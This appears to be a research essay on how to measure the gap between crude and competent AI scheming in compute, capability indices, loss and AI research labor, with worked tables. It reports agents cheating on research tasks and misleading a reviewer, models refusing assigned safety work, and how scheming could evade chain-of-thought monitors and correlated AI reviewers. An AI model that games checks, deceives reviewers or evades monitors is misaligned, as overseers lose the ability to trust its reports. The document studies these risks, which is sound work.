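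After METR published its report on Anthropic in November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist split the ECI by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, which then led the field, and Anthropic showed nothing similar at the time. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company had therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and the frontier was not moving at four times its original pace. nostalgebraist asks why the later change shouldn't simply be explained by large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic about a year after it reached OpenAI. Nobody credited AI agents with the first acceleration, because the agents of that time were not good enough.

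Epoch AI's scores partly support this reading. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But the second figure depends heavily on the last model, and ending the period 12 days earlier, at Claude Opus 4.8, reduces it to about 16. dprkay found the same uncertainty in METR's data, where a jump in capability is hard to distinguish from a lasting change of pace.

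The pace of progress on tasks that computers can check has very probably at least doubled since 2024. OpenAI's pretraining also improved much faster in 2026 than in the three years before. It is still unclear whether the whole field sped up a second time, and whether AI assistance was the main reason.

### The running example on both measures

The highest ECI score rose from 142.7 (o1) in December 2024 to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) by July 2026. At nine points per OOM, that 19.8-point rise is about 2.2 OOMs, slightly more than the earlier estimate of 1.5 to 2.

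The two estimates are not fully independent, because both rely on how much capability Ho and colleagues attributed to extra compute in Meta's LLaMA models. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives 1.8 OOMs, and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 3.8. The ECI check therefore supports the assumed pace of progress but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the size of an OOM.

METR's fitted rates imply that loss fell by about 0.026 in the 14 months to February 2026 and by about 0.065 in the next five months. The total, 0.091, is slightly more than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The figures are for OpenAI, but the model in the July incident was Anthropic's, so they show the pace at one company, not the distance between the two models.

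The measures also give different dates for the halfway point of the running example. It fell in September 2025 by the calendar, in November 2025 by the ECI, when Gemini 3 Pro came out, and in March 2026 by loss. Someone who planned a safety program around the halfway point would have had ten months left if they used the calendar, but only four if they used loss.

### Loss as a limit

OpenAI published its data to support shared limits on loss and other measures. Kaplan welcomes the idea of common measures but names three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Techkoll reports his objection that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities, including on the ECI, while barely changing loss. A laboratory could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still build much more capable models. If Ivanov's result holds for the leading laboratories, a cap on loss could at most halve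 the speed of progress.

Lorica's account of Kaplan's article describes two more problems. A limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment difficulties. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train, then advance quickly once the limit rose. If the interval is measured in loss, a long period without change could therefore come just before a large one.

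### Do these scales track scheming?

Neither scale measures whether a model is inclined to scheme. The ECI scores of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are less than a point apart (142.7 and 141.8), but o1 schemed much more often when Ruan and colleagues gave both models detailed hints. Claude 3 Opus, which scores only 126.5 on the ECI, also schemed in Apollo's first suite, so no single score marks the start of crude scheming.

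The better scale for scheming skill depends on what overseers can see. Citing OpenAI's post, overfeed.news notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's loss, so loss reflects what a model can do without writing its thoughts down. OpenAI's earlier finding that better base models also reason better without written steps supports this, as does GPT-6 Astra's large gain on mathematics without written working. A schemer needs this ability when a monitor reads its reasoning. If oversight relies on such a monitor, the faster fall in loss in 2026 is a warning, even though the ECI shows no break in its trend.

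The ECI is more relevant to schemes that take many steps and much visible work, such as writing malicious code and inventing people to support it, but even for these it may overstate how fast the skill improves. Someone deceiving an attentive overseer gets few attempts and no automatic check on whether each step worked. Those conditions are more like WeirdML's than like those of the tasks on which progress sped up. An estimator without direct tests of scheming at several capability levels should therefore treat a rise in either measure as a reason to test again, not as showing what fraction of the distance to competent scheming models have covered.

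## Counting in AI research labor

Effective compute, loss and the ECI describe the models at each end of the interval. Counting AI research labor instead measures the work that takes a laboratory from one end to the other, and the safety work that people and AI systems do in the meantime. The usual unit is the researcher-year, the work one person of a stated skill does in a year, or about 2,000 hours.

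### Two quantities with one name

Capability labor is the research that moves models from crude to competent scheming, mostly as a side effect of making them more capable in general. Safety labor is the protective research done during the interval. "The interval holds 5,000 researcher-years" could mean that competent scheming is a long way off, if the figure counts capability labor, or that a lot of safety research will be done before it arrives, if the figure counts safety labor.

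Safety labor and capability labor can also change independently. If AI speeds up only capability work, the interval gets shorter and the safety labor done within it shrinks in proportion, but the capability labor needed to cross it stays about the same.

Safety research and capabilities research often overlap. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes reserving perhaps 25% of companies' computing power for safety research, predicts that most research will be a mixture of the two. For example, training a coding agent to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. An estimator can therefore give two figures. The lower one includes only work of little use for building stronger models, such as tests for sabotage, and the higher one includes everything the laboratory calls safety.

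### How to count

Counting people is easy if the laboratory publishes its headcount. The AI part takes four numbers:

AI labor = copies × running time × speed × skill

The number of copies is the average number of agents at work. An agent that runs around the clock works 8,760 hours a year, or about 4.4 human working years. Speed is how quickly an agent produces a piece of work compared with a person, and skill is how much that work is worth compared with the same piece from the stated researcher. The choice of researcher matters a lot, since an agent's work might be worth as much as a new graduate's but only a tenth as much as a leading scientist's.

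Suppose a laboratory employs 400 researchers, 40 of them on safety, and runs 250 agents around the clock. Each agent is three times as fast as a person, but its work is worth a fifth as much as that of the laboratory's average researcher. The laboratory assigns a tenth of its agents to safety. Half of their output is usable, and the human safety team spends eight researcher-years separating it from the rest.

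| Step | Calculation | Researcher-years per year |
|---|---|---|
| People | 400 | 400 |
| AI, by running time | 250 × 4.4 | 1,100 |
| AI, allowing for speed | 1,100 × 3 | 3,300 |
| AI, allowing for skill | 3,300 × 0.2 | 660 |
| AI labor given to safety | 660 × 0.1 | 66 |
| AI safety labor that is usable | 66 × 0.5 | 33 |
| Human safety labor left after checking | 40 − 8 | 32 |
| Total usable safety labor | 33 + 32 | 65 |

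Usable safety labor has risen from 40 to 65 researcher-years, or about 1.6 times, although the agents seem to have made the workforce more than nine times as large before the skill weighting. Capability labor has risen from 360 to 954, or about 2.7 times, assuming it needs no discount because benchmark scores quickly show which ideas work. Safety has therefore fallen behind even though it gets a tenth of the agents, the same share it has of the people.

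Outsiders rarely know how many agents a laboratory runs, but they sometimes know what it spends. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes nine agents that worked in parallel on a problem in training models without correct labels. They closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct labels. The work took 800 cumulative hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Unweighted, those hours equal 0.4 researcher-years of labor, completed in about five days. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a later experiment that cost only about $4 per agent-hour. The $22 includes the cost of training models, while the $4 covers only running the agents.

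In late August 2026, OpenAI was spending $600 a day on agents for its median researcher, which would buy 27 agent-hours at the first price and 150 at the second. The second price fits better because the money was spent on agents, not experiments. But OpenAI's agents may well use more expensive models, so a count based on spending could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

### Why raw totals mislead

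Twice as many workers usually get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate each other's efforts. Economists often model this by raising the number of workers to a power between zero and one. With a power of one half, the example's rise in total labor from 400 to 1,060 researcher-years counts as only a 1.6-fold rise.

Duplication may be worse among AI agents, since copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem. On sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), 98% of the methods they proposed used the same basic approach. Scores kept rising anyway, so refining one approach was worthwhile, but a hundred more copies would probably have added little. Sharing results seemed to help, since in single runs on sycophancy, agents that could read each other's findings closed 23% of the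 gap to a perfect score, compared with 17% for agents that couldn't.

Some steps also have to happen in sequence. Each method in this experiment took about 30 minutes to train. With roughly 150 scored methods per problem, each method took about 1.6 agent-hours if five agents used their full 48 hours. If the 1.1 hours not spent on training all went to reading, thinking and writing code, an agent ten times as fast would finish that work in under seven minutes but still wait half an hour for the training. It would get through methods only 2.6 times as quickly.

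Slower experiments make this worse. If a test of an agent's conduct takes five days, a team can run at most 73 in sequence in a year, however many agents it has. Chen and colleagues expect this to hold back safety research in particular, because some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, whereas feedback on capability is easier to get.

Agents and experiments run on the same chips, so a laboratory that doubles its agents without buying more hardware has less computing power left for testing the agents' ideas.

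### How researchers model it

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released a model that includes these limits. The model first adds up the coding done by people and AI systems, with each doing the tasks it is relatively good at. It then combines coding labor with computing power to calculate how many experiments a laboratory can run. Extra coders can only partly make up for a shortage of computing power. Finally, it multiplies the result by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

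Separating coding from taste matters because AI may master them at different times. AI Futures Project's first milestone is Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. A later one is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project gives 1.5 years at full speed as an illustrative time between them. During that time, a single skill weight would be far too low for writing code and too high for deciding what to study.

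Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has focused on what happens as ideas get harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson ask how much AI software improves each time the total research effort put into it doubles. If 1,000 researcher-years have already gone into a field, the next 1,000 double the total, but the 1,000 after that raise it by only half. A researcher-year late in the interval between crude and competent scheming therefore improves capability less than one at the start, so an estimator who measures the interval in labor should also state how much work came before it.

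### Measured speed-ups

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports the cleanest experiment so far, a pilot. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

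The two models came out about four months apart, so this is a large change. But the comparison is with another AI model, not with unaided people, and the task has an unusually clear measure of success. The figure also includes only active human time, so the work might not finish sooner if the agents run for hours between a person's instructions.

METR's larger study looked at a whole company's results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

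When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. In that case, the lower figure is probably the better guide. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

Neither figure is a multiplier on labor. Progress also depends on computing power, so by the equation Tadepalli uses, it would take about 3.2 times as much labor to produce the 1.9-fold speed-up through labor alone.

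The limits on parallel work do not seem to have stopped the acceleration yet. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power will soon make additional AI labor worthless, but it is weaker than it seems, because a company that buys more computing power as its agents improve may never run short.

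Companies' own estimates need care because their safety rules can depend on them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that Anthropic meets when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks METR's report shows it already has.

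In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was defensible, but readers were unlikely to guess from it that the estimate was so close to two.

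### How well AI does safety research

AI agents are already good at safety problems with a clear score. Chen and colleagues gave agents ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). For each, the agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and built on whatever scored best. A method had to leave the model's general abilities largely intact, and the agents could not copy a stronger model's answers or see the test questions.

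Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers.

The 28 human researchers had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and published on one of the failures. They contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers submitted one version of each idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could try repeatedly, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

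These figures still give a rough skill weight. With five agents working, 6.4 hours is 32 agent-hours. On the four failures where a human idea achieved anything without damaging the model, the average was 8.6 hours, or 43 agent-hours. The human researchers averaged about four ideas per failure, which took at most 34 hours. An agent-hour on these problems therefore achieved roughly as much as a human hour. The agents' advantage came more from costing less and working longer than from speed, since running an agent cost $4 an hour and the human researchers were paid $150.

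The agents also did well on a more realistic problem. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not been through most of its safety training. The improved model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, while the released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. However, the agent was working directly to improve the audit result, while Anthropic's training also has to address many problems the audit doesn't cover.

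Judging which safety research is worth doing seems to be much harder for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The study used these scores to select 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers agreed with that choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

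The model scored 10 points above chance (50%), which is 37% of the researchers' 27-point advantage. With better data, this would suggest a skill weight of 0.37, but the uncertainty is about ten points either way, so the true weight could be anywhere from zero to about 0.7. Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the top scorers on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. General progress has therefore not reliably improved this skill, or the benchmark is too small to show it.

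The test's format may explain part of the models' difficulty. Each proposal answered a motivating question, and models gave too much weight to how well it did so, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. The human standard is also unreliable. Before discussion, and without selection for confidence, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so Baig and colleagues had to search for cases where human judgement was worth matching.

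Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it could think for longer. Skill therefore trades off against the number of copies, since the same hardware can run many agents that think briefly or fewer that think for longer.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a broader test of research taste, also found that AI did worse than people. It had six models write over 90,000 proposals from literature up to 2025 and compared them with what human researchers published in 2026. Expert reviewers, who did not know which were which, found the AI proposals furthest behind the human work in expected success and closest to it in presentation.

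These weak results are compatible with the agents' success on problems with a clear score. When a trial takes half an hour and produces a score, an agent can make up for poor taste by trying 150 things. Chen and colleagues found that starting agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference to their final results, as one would expect if trial and error produced most of the gains. But if a project takes four months and nobody can score the result, choosing the wrong project wastes all four months. The skill weight should be near one for the first kind of work and much lower for the second, which includes some of the most important questions about scheming.

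frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, gives examples of work that is hard to score, such as finding out whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. People also still have to decide which scores are worth raising. If AI does most of the measurable work, human researchers will have more time for this, and their own labor becomes more valuable.

### A discount for trust and checking

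The AI workers doing safety research on scheming may themselves be schemers, a problem most research doesn't have. Even a few schemers could do more harm than their share of the work suggests.

So far there is little sign of deliberate sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, and confirmed no cases. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused the work. A count of running agents would include those that refused, even though they contributed nothing.

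A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues examined, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight of the 39, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules, which comes close to crude scheming by an AI safety researcher. None of the cheating methods were among the reported results. The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, the model it was checking.

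*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no AI involved is scheming. A central concern is that the AIs doing the research share weights, training and data, so their errors are correlated. If ten independent reviewers each miss a fault 30% of the time, all ten will miss it about six times in a million, but ten copies of one model with the same blind spot could all miss it 30% of the time.

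Human checking avoids this problem but takes a lot of work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which AI agents carried out safety research. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes in dense jargon, and researchers who read them often misunderstood what had happened.

The discount has to cover rejected work, the time spent checking, and the damage from bad work that passes, which is easy to leave out. In the worked example, 33 researcher-years of AI safety labor survived checking. Suppose five of them contain a fault, and each of those five wastes three more years of other people's work before someone finds it. The laboratory then loses 20 researcher-years, and its usable safety labor falls from 65 to 45, compared with 40 without any AI. Two more such faults would leave it with less usable safety labor than if it had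 not used AI.

The right discount also changes over the interval. Near the crude end, reviewers catch most sabotage, so projects mainly lose the time spent on review. Near the competent end, reviewers miss most of it by definition, and work that nobody can verify independently may be useless or harmful. Agents are also most numerous and most skilled near the competent end, so an estimator who applies the early discount to late agents will greatly overstate how much safety research the interval contains.

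This is much less of a problem for tasks whose scores anyone can check, and frmsaul suggests giving such tasks even to AI systems that nobody trusts. *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that AIs could do a huge amount of work on methods for detecting scheming and evaluating AI output. If those methods can be tested against cases with known answers, some of the early labor can go towards reducing the discount on later labor. That is a good reason to do this work while scheming is still crude and people can tell whether the agents are doing it honestly.

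### The running example in research labor

Nobody outside the laboratories can count researcher-years of either kind for the 19 months from December 2024 to July 2026. Anthropic could count its own, since METR was able to review its headcount and AI use, but it would still have to choose the skill weights. Outsiders can count agent-hours in single published experiments, but these are only a small part of the total for a company or the field.

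METR's result allows an indirect estimate of capability research at Anthropic. Progress continued at the old pace for the first ten months of the period, up to October 2025. If it was 1.9 times as fast throughout the next nine, those months contained about 17 months of progress at the old pace, which brings the total to 27. The 95% interval for the rate gives a total of 24 to 35 months, and the rate for all developers, 1.4, gives about 23.

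AI labor may account for four of those 27 months, or a few more. The acceleration added about eight months, and if AI caused 80% of it, as METR tentatively suggests for the recent acceleration, AI added six and a half. Tadepalli's correction for computing power would reduce this to less than four. Both figures are probably too high, because METR thinks that other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Almost all of the AI contribution must have come near the end. When the AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025, one of the model's creators estimated that AI multiplied the speed of software research by only 1.1. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

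Safety labor has no similar shortcut, because no index measures safety progress the way the ECI measures capability. The experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Baig and colleagues came out in August 2026, just after the running example ends, so even their skill weights describe slightly later models. Applying a weight of one to measurable safety work throughout the 19 months would be a mistake, since the agents of December 2024 could not have done most of that work.

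## Converting between units when progress speeds up

The earlier counts of effective compute multiplied a yearly rate by a number of years, which works only if the rate is constant. If the rate changes during the interval, an estimator needs to hold another quantity fixed and work out the rest from it. The best candidate is distance, the number of OOMs of effective compute between crude and competent scheming. The estimator can assume that this number stays the same however quickly developers progress.

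### From OOMs to years

Let D be the number of OOMs in the interval and r the number that developers cross in a year. If r is constant, the interval lasts D/r years. Davidson used this shortcut in his work on takeoff, dividing distance by average speed. If r changes, each small piece of distance dx takes dx/r years, and adding up the pieces gives the total time:

T = ∫₀ᴰ dx / r(x)

Here x is the number of OOMs already crossed. Ord (2026) uses the same kind of integral in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* to find how long an AI system takes to reach a given capability when its speed of improvement depends on its current capability.

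Take an interval of six OOMs. At 1.5 OOMs a year it lasts 4 years, and at 6 a year it lasts 1 year. Now suppose the pace starts at 1.5 and rises in a straight line as the OOMs go by, reaching 6 at the end. Then r(x) = 1.5 + 0.75x, and

T = ln(6/1.5) / 0.75 ≈ 1.85 years

Averaging the two speeds gives 3.75 OOMs a year and an interval of 1.6 years, which is too short because the field spends more time on the slow part of the distance than on the fast part. That answer would be right if the pace rose linearly over time. In this example the pace rises linearly over distance, so it grows exponentially over time, doubling about every 11 months. An estimator who writes only "rising from 1.5 to 6" hasn't said which kind of rise they mean, and the difference changes the answer by three months.

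The time is also spread unevenly across the OOMs. The first three OOMs take about 15 months and the last three about seven and a half. The first OOM alone takes six and a half months, and the last takes two. So when models have covered half the OOMs to competent scheming, only a third of the time is left.

The pace can also fall. In Davidson's simple model, which leaves out any help from AI, effective compute initially grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year. The rate drops to about 0.4 once developers can no longer increase the share of the world's AI chips they use for a single training run. The same integral applies when the pace falls, but the later OOMs take longest.

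### From years to public generations

If developers release c public generations a year, the number of generations in the interval is the integral of c/r over the same distance. With a new generation every six months, the six-OOM interval contains eight generations at the slow pace, two at the fast pace, and about 3.7 when the pace rises from slow to fast.

Each of these generations is 0.75 OOMs beyond the last at the slow pace and 3 OOMs beyond it at the fast pace. When the pace rises, the first three steps are about 0.9, 1.3 and 1.9 OOMs, so the models that testers most need to understand are also the least like the ones they have already studied. Ord argues that AI-driven progress could make the jump between releases larger and so remove society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

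Developers might instead release a model whenever they have gained 0.75 OOMs. The interval would then always contain eight generations, but at the fast pace a new one would arrive every six or seven weeks. Each generation would be a small step from the last, but testers would have hardly any time to examine it. Converting between generations and years therefore requires an assumption about how developers will time their releases.

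In the running example, the 19 months contained about 27 months of progress at Anthropic's older pace, according to METR's central estimate of the speed-up. At the newer pace, which is 1.9 times as fast, the same progress would take about 14 months. If those 14 months also contained four or five generations, a new one would arrive roughly every three months, and an investigation as long as the twelve-week one into the July incident would take up nearly all the time between generations.

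### Adding research labor

To bring in labor, the estimator needs to know how the pace responds to it. Most models of AI research make the pace proportional to labor raised to a power:

r = k × L^λ

L is the amount of research labor used at one time, k is a constant, and λ (lambda) measures how well the work divides among more researchers. Doubling the labor doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5. Economists call this shortfall the stepping-on-toes effect.

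If labor is m times as large throughout the interval, the time and the total labor change as follows:

new time = old time / m^λ

new total labor = old total labor × m^(1−λ)

Suppose 1,000 researchers would take 4 years to cross the interval, or 4,000 researcher-years. AI systems then add the work of another 9,000 researchers, so labor is ten times as large. The table gives the result for several values of λ.

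| Case | Years | Total researcher-years | Human researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI labor | 4 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Ten times the labor, λ = 0.5 | 1.26 | 12,650 | 1,260 |
| Ten times the labor, λ = 0.75 | 0.71 | 7,110 | 710 |
| Ten times the labor, λ = 1 | 0.40 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Ten times the labor, λ = 1.4 | 0.16 | 1,590 | 160 |

When λ is 1, ten times as many researchers finish the same work in a tenth of the time, so the total labor in the interval doesn't change. When λ is 0.5, they finish only about 3.2 times as fast because much of their effort is wasted. They need almost a third of the original time, so the total labor more than triples.

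Human labor always falls in proportion to calendar time, because the number of people stays at 1,000. If 100 of them work on safety, they would do 400 researcher-years of work in the original interval, but only about 126 when λ is 0.5 and 40 when it is 1. An interval can therefore contain three times as much research as before but less than a third as much human labor.

Total safety labor over the interval holds steady only if usable safety labor per year grows by the same factor as the pace of progress. In the previous section's invented laboratory, AI multiplied usable safety labor by about 1.6 and capability labor by about 2.7. With λ at 0.5, the interval shrinks by a factor of 1.6, so the laboratory does about as much safety work as it would have done without AI. With λ at 1, it does almost 40% less. A higher λ therefore makes AI agents look more useful for research but worsens the outlook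 for safety work, unless the agents do a larger share of that work.

When labor grows during the interval, the same method gives total labor as the integral of L/r over the distance. Suppose the rise from 1.5 to 6 OOMs a year comes entirely from extra labor. If λ is 1, labor must grow fourfold, and the interval still contains 4,000 researcher-years. If λ is 0.5, labor must grow sixteenfold, and the total is 10,000 researcher-years. Calendar time is 1.85 years in both cases, so the original 1,000 people contribute 1,850 researcher-years.

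### How large λ is

Estimates of λ cover every row of the table. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu (2025), assumes that λ is at most 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75. It acknowledges that λ is hard to estimate because its effect is difficult to separate from that of ideas getting harder to find. In the previous section's figures, 3.2 times the labor makes progress 1.9 times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.55.

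The value of 1.4 comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, who averaged central estimates for three areas of AI research. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. This more likely reflects the rapid growth of computing power in the same years as the workforce grew than researchers greatly helping each other. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates from that period may credit software research with gains that came from more computing power, and that counting published authors measures labor imperfectly. A value between 0.5 and 1 is a more cautious choice for a conversion.

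Better historical data might not settle the matter because, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the level of AI technology has no natural unit. Past growth rates can therefore show how λ compares with the rate at which ideas get harder to find, but not the value of λ itself. An experiment could do better. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, for a fixed period. The results would show when extra agents start mostly duplicating each other's work.

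The estimator can use the table without knowing how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each step needs more research than the last in both the original case and the one with ten times the labor, so the growing difficulty cancels out of the comparison. That rate matters when AI progress itself supplies the extra labor, because labor then has to grow faster than the difficulty.

### When progress supplies its own labor

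Chan and colleagues work through this case for a future in which AI has fully automated AI research. Software quality, A, then determines how much research labor there is, and its growth follows the equation

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant and β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Starting from a first doubling of 4.5 months, they find that progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at the starting pace would then take about five weeks.

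Under the same assumptions, the first OOM (factor of ten) in software quality takes about 11 months, the second between four and five, and the third less than two. Six OOMs take about 19 months, compared with seven and a half years at the starting pace. The first three OOMs take almost all of that time, so an error about where crude scheming starts could change the interval's length far more than an error about where competent scheming starts.

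Tadepalli's results are less explosive. He calculates whether, with a fixed number of people and chips, each doubling of past research effort makes the next one come sooner. It does if a quantity he calls the binding returns is above 1. Its median in his simulations is 0.99, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 2.21, and progress keeps accelerating in 49% of them. He doesn't treat 49% as a probability, because the simulations draw on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. Still, the result makes a constant pace after automation about as defensible as a rising one, so it is worth calculating the interval between crude and competent scheming both ways.

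### Where the formulas break

The labor formula assumes that research produces all of the progress. But some OOMs come from larger training runs, and adding researchers doesn't speed up chip production. Suppose physical compute contributed 0.5 of the original 1.5 OOMs a year and continued at that rate. Ten times the labor with λ at 0.5 would then raise the pace to about 3.7 OOMs a year. The interval would last 1.64 years, rather than the 1.26 the formula gives, and take 16,400 researcher-years. Even with λ at 1, the number of researcher-years would rise from 4,000 to about 5,700.

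It also treats AI labor and human labor as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that in standard models, enough first-year computer science students could together outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, as a researcher. In his own model, AI can do only some research tasks, and the tasks that only people can do slow down the rest. Under his central assumption about how easily tasks substitute for one another, 1,000 people plus AI labor equal to another 9,000 do the work of 10,000 researchers only if AI can do at least 90% of the tasks. If AI can do half of them, they do the work of about 4,200. In that case, with λ at 1, the interval lasts almost a year instead of less than five months.

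When computing power for experiments is scarce, λ falls as labor grows. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example formula in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI labor would speed up software progress only about 30 times, because experiments would still need chips. At that maximum speed, a four-year interval would shrink to about seven weeks. If the formula gives compute and labor equal weight, ten times the labor makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and a hundred times the labor makes it six times as fast. λ is effectively 0.44 for the first tenfold increase and 0.33 for the second, so an exponent measured on a modest increase in labor is too high for a large one.

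Trammell goes further and argues that no constant value of λ can be right for very large increases in labor. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try out improvements and build on the results. A project can absorb only so much labor at any moment, though better tools can raise that limit. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer might be able to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. That is 20,000 times the 1,000 researchers in the example. The formula would shrink four years to less than two hours with λ at 1, and to about ten days even with λ at 0.5, but a single frontier training run can take three months.

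Training time also delays the feedback. Ord defines the generation time as the time it takes to go from one AI system to the improved system that replaces it in research, which is unrelated to public generations. The integral for r assumes that every gain speeds up research immediately. If the laboratory instead replaces its research model every six months, and the pace stays level in between, r takes about 2.16 years to rise from 1.5 to 6, rather than 1.85. Ord shows that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, progress can still accelerate very quickly, but it can't become infinitely fast at a finite date, as it does in some of the equations.

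A jump in capability is harder to deal with. Davidson's framework assumes that capabilities improve continuously, and he adjusted his final estimates by eye to allow for jumps that his model couldn't represent. Suppose a single discovery advances the field by three of the six OOMs at once. At a constant 1.5 OOMs a year, this cuts the interval from 4 years to 2. If the pace is rising from 1.5 to 6 OOMs a year, the reduction depends on where the jump happens. A jump over the first three OOMs shortens the interval by about 15 months. A jump over the last three shortens it by only 7.5 months, but it also eliminates all the models just short of competence.

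These examples assume that the distance stays at six OOMs. But a new training method could also make models much better at deception than their general ability would suggest, so that competent scheming arrives after two OOMs instead of six. Converting to another unit carries over any error in the distance. Changes in oversight can also shift the point at which scheming becomes competent. An estimator who expects either change should calculate the interval for several values of D before turning to λ.

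### Strawberry Calm's table

In the 2025 paper that argued the interval is close to empty, Strawberry Calm included a table relating OOMs, years and GPT generations. It assumes that one GPT generation takes three OOMs of effective compute and that developers cross three OOMs every two years, or 1.5 a year. The last column below, which is not in the original, shows what happens if the pace jumps to 6 OOMs a year at the level Strawberry Calm calls "Professional", where AI can automate AI research.

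| Level | OOMs beyond 2025 | Effective compute | Date at the 2025 pace | Date if the pace jumps at "Professional" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 | 10²⁷ | 2025 | 2025 |
| GPT-6 | 6 | 10³³ | 2029 | 2029 |
| Professional | 12 | 10³⁹ | 2033 | 2033 |
| Best human | 18 | 10⁴⁵ | 2037 | 2034 |
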